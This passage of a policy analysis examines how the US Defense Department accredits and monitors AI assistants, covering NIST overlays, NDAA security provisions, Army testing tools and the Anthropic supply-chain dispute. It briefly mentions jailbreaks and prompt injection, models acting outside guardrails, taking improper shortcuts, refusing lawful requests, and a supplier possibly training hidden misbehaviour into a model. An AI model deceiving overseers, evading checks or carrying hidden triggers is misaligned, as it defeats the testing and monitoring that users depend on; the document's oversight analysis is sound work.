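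The number of agents makes this problem worse. The first 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil mostly write text, but if even 1% had added a new connection, security staff would have had about 1,000 changes to analyse.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A supplier of ordinary software can list what an update changes, but a model's developer can't fully describe how a new version will behave. Two successive models from one company have differed more than tenfold in how often the same attacks succeed. Evidence about the old model's behaviour therefore doesn't carry over to its replacement, though evidence about hosting does, because the new model runs in the same cloud behind the same encryption.

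An ATO in the Defense Department has traditionally lasted up to three years. If a platform offers models from three companies and each company releases a new version every two months, the platform will have gone through 54 versions by the time a three-year ATO expires. The headquarters could ask the vendor to keep its assistant on one exact version until the next has been tested, though this would also delay improvements.

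Finally, the official who signed the accreditation was weighing one mission against one set of risks. It is sensible to accept a small chance that the assistant will give a wrong answer about leave rules. Another headquarters that wants to order ammunition through the same assistant has much more to lose, and that decision belongs to whoever would be accountable for the loss.

An IL5 accreditation does show that the cloud is a reasonable place for sensitive unclassified data, which spares the headquarters most of the work on hosting. If nobody has accredited an assistant, that is a good reason not to connect it to anything, and a stronger argument than accreditation provides for connecting it.

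### Controls and tests written for AI

NIST is trying to fill the gap with overlays. An overlay adapts agencies' existing controls to one kind of system by adding to them, changing them or filling in values they leave blank. For example, the least-privilege control lets each organisation decide when to review access, but an overlay for agents could require a review every time somebody connects a tool.

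The case for this approach is mainly practical. As NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, many organisations already have staff and procedures for implementing the controls and checking that they work. They wouldn't have to learn a new system for AI.

NIST has made slow progress on its control overlays for AI. It originally aimed to issue the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it published *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline that precedes a first draft. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists planned overlays for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents, but NIST had posted no draft of any of the three when it updated the page on 20 October.

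Even when finished, the overlays may have a limited effect, because NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. An authorizing official could require them, but could also write a sensible list of tests today and require those without waiting for the overlays.

Congress has been more forceful. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Defense Department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), lists prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) among the threats the policy must address, and calls for standards on testing, auditing and monitoring. A report to Congress on gaps in current practice was due by 31 August. The act doesn't require the department to publish either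 document, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it met the deadlines or what an assessor now has to test.

The next section of the act requires the department to write security requirements for companies that develop or host its AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The requirements must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and protection for the most capable systems should be similar to that of national security systems. This is worth doing because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model. However, protecting a model from theft and tampering doesn't prevent it from making mistakes, such as requesting the wrong quantity of fuel.

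Under the same section, the secretary must weigh the harm of slowing AI down against the security benefit of each requirement. There is a fair case for this, since heavy requirements could drive suppliers away and leave staff with older, less resistant models. But a delay can easily be counted in days, while nobody can count the incidents that a requirement prevented, so the comparison will tend to favour speed.

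A third provision requires a department-wide framework for assessing models, with standards for performance, testing and security, by June 2027. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the act doesn't require a list of prohibited or high-risk uses like the one in an earlier Biden administration framework. Such a list would be useful for assistants because a model's suitability depends heavily on what an office connects it to.

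The defence act for fiscal 2027 is not law yet. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 3 December, Senate leaders were preparing to attach it to a year-end spending package (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes subcommittee text from May with several provisions that bear on accreditation, though they may change or be removed before a final vote. One would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents, including any case where an AI system operates outside its approved guardrails, even if it does no damage. For the most serious incidents, someone would have to confirm that any planned fixes are in place before the department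 continues using the system.

Such a programme would give authorizing officials a record, which they now lack, of how assistants have failed in other offices. It would also protect people who report in good faith. But people can only report incidents they notice, and Anthropic took weeks to notice the false police tip.

Another provision would require a framework for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include adversarial testing and a registry that tracks each system's version history, performance and security status. The registry would help with the problem of replaced models, because officials could see which version the tests covered. The measurement requirements are less reassuring, because they cover speed but not how many faults the evaluations find or miss. The department would have to measure how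 long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update a system, and report each year on its progress towards the 30-day goal.

The Army can already test the model itself with ARGUS, the Army Responsible-AI Guardrail Utility System, which has more than 1,000 tests. According to Hochenberg, Foteini Argiropoulos, the computer scientist who presented ARGUS in June, explained the need for it by saying that the department was deploying language models fast and asking, "But are these actually going to be safe?"

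ARGUS is the most direct of these attempts, and it already exists. It can give an authorizing official evidence about a model's behaviour that inspecting a data centre could not. But even a perfect score wouldn't establish how often the model fails in use, because the tests aren't a random sample of the inputs it will receive.

A bigger limitation is that a test of the model covers only part of the assistant. A model's ARGUS score would be the same whether the headquarters gave it the search tool or the supply tool. Hochenberg's account also gives no minimum score for authorizing a model. Without one, two officials could both follow the process and make opposite decisions from the same results.

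DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that the Army is paying about $6.3 million for GUARD, a prototype for the monitoring step that is meant to detect unpredictable behaviour in AI-enabled systems. If it works, it could catch some behaviour that pre-deployment tests miss.

### Faster authorization

Getting an ATO often takes months, and the delay creates security risks. An office that waits half a year for a new model keeps using an older one, which may be easier to attack. Staff who find the approved tools too slow may also do the work at home on a commercial assistant. A faster process can therefore improve security if it cuts waiting and paperwork but keeps the same tests.

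The Defense Department announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025 to replace what it saw as a slow process of checklists and manual reviews. The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations) and relies on automation, continuous monitoring and reuse of earlier assessments. The case for it is good, especially for assistants, because a report that was accurate on the day of signing is of little use when the model changes every two months. Continuous monitoring could show the official what is running now.

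One objection to automated monitoring is that it covers what software can easily measure. A dashboard can show a missing patch or an account with too many permissions, but it will show that the assistant has started to misread supply requests only if somebody has built a test for that and decided what result should raise an alarm. Without such a test, a row of green indicators could make an official more confident than the evidence justifies.

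In June 2026 Army staff were still using test results from the older framework, now with help from AI. *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) describes a tool that reads those results and works out how far a system meets the department's 91 zero-trust activities. One agent checks for compliance, and a second investigates the gaps and points staff to the relevant policies. In a pilot on the Army's food management system, the tool took about five minutes to do a review that takes a human expert a week, and it was 89% accurate.

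If that figure means that the tool judged 89% of the activities correctly, it got about ten of the 91 wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on which kind of errors it made. If the tool wrongly reports that a control is missing, checking takes somebody an hour, but if it wrongly reports that a control is present, it could leave a vulnerability that nobody looks for. An expert who spent a day checking the tool's work would still save most of the week.

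The department's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further than the construct. It calls for the newest models to be available to staff within 30 days of public release, and it sets up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. According to the strategy, moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned models, which don't always do what people intend.

That reasoning is somewhat persuasive for an assistant that drafts memos, because the officer can correct a bad draft and a rival's staff may already have a better tool. The department has also found the goal difficult to meet. ChatGPT took more than six months to go from announcement to availability on GenAI.mil, although adding a new company's model is presumably harder than updating one from a company already on the platform.

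A thirty-day deadline leaves little time to learn how a model fails. The results from the stronger attacker came about two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, so even an official who had tested the model thoroughly within the deadline would have signed based on the reassuring July figure.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected more broadly to the department's projects with frontier AI companies. Khlaaf argued that commercial models pose a greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes, and that officials had clearly not assessed them properly. Khlaaf accepted that some research contracts might not need such assessments, but thought they were essential for work on critical national security problems. Commercial models get a great deal of public testing that a purpose-built military model would not, but that testing rarely involves military tasks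 and can't cover the tools a headquarters adds.

The headquarters could keep most of the speed by authorizing the model and its tools on different schedules. It could offer a new model for chat and drafting within 30 days and keep the supply tool on the older model until longer tests are done. Staff would quickly get a better model for writing, and the model with the shortest track record would have the fewest privileges.

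The waiver board is harder to judge. Some reviews are duplicates, and openly removing one does less harm than quietly ignoring it. Federal law requires agencies to run and test a security programme, but much of the detailed process comes from the department's own instructions, so the board can probably waive a good deal of it. But it could remove an old check before anyone has written a new one for AI. After a waiver, the authorizing official is also still responsible for the remaining risk but has less information about it.

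According to AFCEA, Congress also used the fiscal 2026 act to require the services' chief information officers to set up an expedited review for products seeking an ATO.

### Project Gatekeeper

The Army responded with Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026. Companies can submit code for automatic testing by the Army's software platform, even before they bid for a contract. Chiulli, who wrote the NGC2 memo and is now the Army's acting chief information officer, wants vendors to log in, submit their code and get a "green check mark" within minutes, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). One of his complaints in the memo was that NGC2 hosted outside applications the Army had never assessed, and Gatekeeper makes assessing them much easier.

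Code that passes moves into a level 5 environment, from which the company can distribute it to Army users. For now, only vendors with a Defense Department access card can use Gatekeeper, but the Army plans to open it to anyone with an account on Login.gov, the government's public sign-in service. Chiulli is also asking the other military branches to accept Gatekeeper's results so that they don't have to build their own versions.

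AI models are not part of the testing yet. *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026) reported that on 20 November Chiulli expected to add them in the next quarter, which would mean early 2027. Chiulli also said the first phase would use OpenAI's tools. The Army first wants to find out which checks the models do better than its existing scanners, so that it doesn't pay for the same work twice. It will probably admit other companies' models and open-source ones later.

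The case for Gatekeeper rests partly on AI. GovCIO Media's *Army Targets New DevSecOps Initiative to Speed Code Reviews* reports that Chiulli sees AI increasing the number of vulnerabilities the Army must handle, and that quicker authorization gives companies a reason to share their code. A small firm with no government contacts can find its mistakes early, when they are cheap to fix. David Wright, the chief architect at the Army's software centre, said the idea was "not to lessen the security requirements" but to make the process more accessible.

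Wright's assurance is credible as far as the existing requirements go, since running the same test in minutes instead of months doesn't make it easier to pass. But OpenAI sells assistants to the department and would also help check software for the Army, possibly including its competitors' products. Chiulli plans to have companies use their own accounts with the model provider, so that only they can see the records of flaws in their code. That protects their secrets, but it doesn't make the checker independent. Adding other providers would help more, especially if no model ever checked its own developer's software.

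Scanning code also reveals little about a language model. An assistant's behaviour comes largely from its model's weights, and no code scanner can infer the model's intentions from them. Gatekeeper could find a bug in the software that files a fuel request, which would be valuable because that software enforces the 9,000-litre limit. An authorizing official would still have to decide whether this version of the model should be able to call that software.

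## What authority the vendor keeps after delivery

An authorizing official decides what an assistant is allowed to do on a government network, but the company that supplied the model may also keep some power over the assistant. The supplier therefore belongs on the list of privilege holders, along with the officer, the administrators and the assistant.

A vendor can limit an assistant through a contract or through technology, and public debate often treats the two as the same. Suppose the contract for the headquarters assistant forbids ammunition requests. If an officer makes one anyway, the assistant may still file it, and the ammunition will arrive. The vendor can complain, sue or end the contract, but only if it finds out. If the vendor could switch off the supply tool from its own offices, it could stop the ammunition request, though it might also stop requests for fuel. The vendor holds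 a privilege on the headquarters' system only in the second case.

### What a supplier can still do

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, draws on sworn accounts from Anthropic executives, which the department did not rebut. The accounts describe Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that the department has used through other companies' platforms since March 2025. The table compares Claude Gov with Anthropic's ordinary commercial service.

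| Power | Commercial service | Claude Gov on the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Update the model | Anthropic can change which model answers | Anthropic must train a new model, and the department tests and approves it |
| Withdraw the model | Anthropic can cut off access | Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model |
| Set refusals | Through training | Through training, before delivery only |
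| See prompts | Safeguards can inspect activity as it happens | Anthropic cannot see prompts |
| Run safety filters | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and cannot intervene |

A vendor can quickly withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the White House issued a directive banning foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for every user, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). An agency that relies on a hosted model is therefore exposed to decisions by the vendor and by anyone who can give the vendor orders.

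On an isolated network, the supplier's influence comes mostly before delivery. Training builds refusals into the model, so they remain after the supplier has lost all access. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had some prompts refused because it was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. A supplier can also decline to provide the next model, which leaves the customer with one that gradually becomes outdated.

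A supplier could also gain access through staff with security clearances. The department granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting so the company could support classified projects. But in deployment, Anthropic only provided the model and responded to feedback, and it did not run or supervise the department's evaluations.

This evidence covers only Anthropic's access. The company handed its models to the department or to a main contractor, and outside cloud providers helped test them. Whoever runs those platforms may well hold administrator privileges that Anthropic lacks.

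### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

The department's version of Anthropic's usage policy always prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions that mattered in the dispute. By January 2026 the policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

The department worked under these terms without treating them as a security risk. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

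Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

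Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a threat to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government.

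Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some other agencies up to six months to do so. Hegseth directed the department to apply the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on unrelated business.

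The formal designation is dated 3 March and rests on two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, emailed Amodei about draft contract language: "I think we are very close here." Lin found that hard to reconcile with the memo Michael had written two days before the email, in which he called the company an unacceptable threat.

### What each side said about switching the model off

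Michael set out the government's whole rationale in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but did not explain how.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public sector business, stated under oath that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for classified deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

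In one of his two sworn declarations, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibition. In the other, he described an unnamed Anthropic executive questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. No one disputes that Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

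Neither declaration describes a technical power. If an officer had gone ahead without calling, Anthropic might have had a claim for breach of contract, but there is no evidence that it could have stopped the model.

By the summer, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that the company might secretly change a future model before delivery. This is a better argument, because tests show only how a model responds to the prompts somebody tried. A dishonest supplier could train a model to misbehave only in situations testers were unlikely to think of.

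Lin replied that the department tests each model on prompts resembling its real work and controls when a new one goes into use. The government offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate, and it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The worry is a good reason to test every supplier's models rigorously, but it justifies singling out Anthropic only if the company is unusually likely to cheat. To argue that it is, the government relied on a loss of trust, which it tied partly to Anthropic's public statements.

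### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the results conflict.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Supply-chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
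| Motive for the designation | Retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice | The company had no chance to respond beforehand | The company had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, so a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and that the government had violated the First and Fifth Amendments. But she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

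The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whether or not the motive is bad. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, objects that this reading could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made much the same point in dissent. She thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion through deceptive means.

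The majority had some evidence of technical limits. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce through technology. Both descriptions can be right, because the usage policy is a contract term and the refusals come from training. A department that objects to the refusals could ask for a model trained differently, but rewriting the usage policy would not remove them.

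If the judges' questions in May are a guide, the majority's ruling also relied on the models' unpredictability. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description would apply equally to the models that have replaced Claude.

The September ruling has the greater effect on military networks, because the label it upheld bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling lets the government punish American firms for refusing its demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. That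 day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### "Any lawful use" and the other suppliers

The demand on Anthropic was part of a general policy. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 requires "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services.

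The "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's contractual limits and leaves those set by law and by the department's own rules. It doesn't give an assistant any privileges. Under the clause, the headquarters could still cap fuel requests at 9,000 litres, and the model could still refuse a lawful request because of its training. The disputed draft of OpenAI's contract update, which included a request for "minimal refusal rates", would have gone further than the clause because it concerned how the model behaves.

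The Department of War announced in May that its agreements with OpenAI and Google were both for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, and it listed no exceptions for either company. Readers can take the phrase as reassurance that use will stay within the law or as permission for any lawful use. The announcement does not show whether either company may run its own filters, see logs or place staff on site, so it supports only a limited comparison of the two agreements.

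In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on. His verdict deserves caution because he runs a competitor and wrote the memo on the day the government banned his company. But it is fair to ask whether any supplier controls its own filter, because a filter the department can switch off is not a technical limit and works only as long as the department chooses to leave it on.

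### Several suppliers instead of one

The dispute also showed how much influence a supplier can have because it is hard to replace. In early March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline that fell at about the start of September. The department was still moving classified work off them on 10 September, when Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. The change took more than six months even though Anthropic had offered to help.

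Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. The department now wants a design that prevents "AI vendor lock", partly by using open-source models. An open-source developer has little power over a customer that already has a copy of the weights, although the model keeps whatever behaviour the developer trained into it.

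Having several suppliers protects the department if one raises its prices, withdraws a model or refuses a use. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown researcher, told DefenseScoop that it also helps users learn, because they can compare answers and see that the systems don't all work the same way.

Those differences also make testing slower and more expensive. Suppose the headquarters tests each model with each of its four tools. One model needs four sets of tests and three models need twelve. Each new version from a supplier adds four more. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and models differ widely in how often they take improper shortcuts. If the headquarters tests only its usual model, the others are of little use as emergency replacements, because nobody knows how they behave with the supply tool.

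The policy still allows some dependence on a single company. Three models from three developers may all run in one company's cloud, and that company could interrupt all of them at once.

### A veto or a check

The case against a supplier's limits is mainly about accountability. Officers answer to their commanders, and the commanders to elected leaders, but nobody in that chain appointed a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thinks a supplier of essential technology creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael's account of having to phone Anthropic for an exception is the clearest example, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't plan around a decision the company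 hasn't made yet.

The first argument for the limits is that a developer has seen its model fail in many settings, and the model may be bad at a task even if the task is lawful. Amodei presented the prohibitions as a judgment about how the models behave, not about how to run military operations. Refusing to sell for certain uses can also slow a government down where the law has not kept up with the technology, as Anthropic believes is true of surveillance.

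How much authority the vendor keeps depends largely on whether both sides know the limits in advance. The department can read a fixed prohibition before signing and buy elsewhere if it is too restrictive. A right to approve each exception is much closer to a veto. But the two can be hard to tell apart, because someone has to interpret a fixed prohibition. The D.C. Circuit, for example, noted a disagreement over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an operation already under way.

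The reliability argument is also stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer knows better than others how often its model misidentifies something, and better results could one day justify lifting the prohibition. But an AI company has no particular authority on the political question of whether the law protects Americans' privacy well enough, though like any other company it may decline to take part in surveillance.

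Both sides can overstate the effect of a contract term on an isolated network. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or stop its model, so it could not halt an operation and probably would not have learned of a forbidden use unless somebody told it. The term still had some force because department lawyers could have advised against a use that broke the contract, but it would have done little to restrain officials who chose to ignore it.

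Competition further weakens the check. If one company refuses a use and several others accept "any lawful use", the refusal mostly determines who gets the contract. The department can still limit its assistants for its own reasons, such as by keeping an unreliable model away from any tool that assigns targets. Unlike a supplier's contract term, that limit could be enforced by software on a network the supplier can't see, and it would be set by people inside the chain of command.
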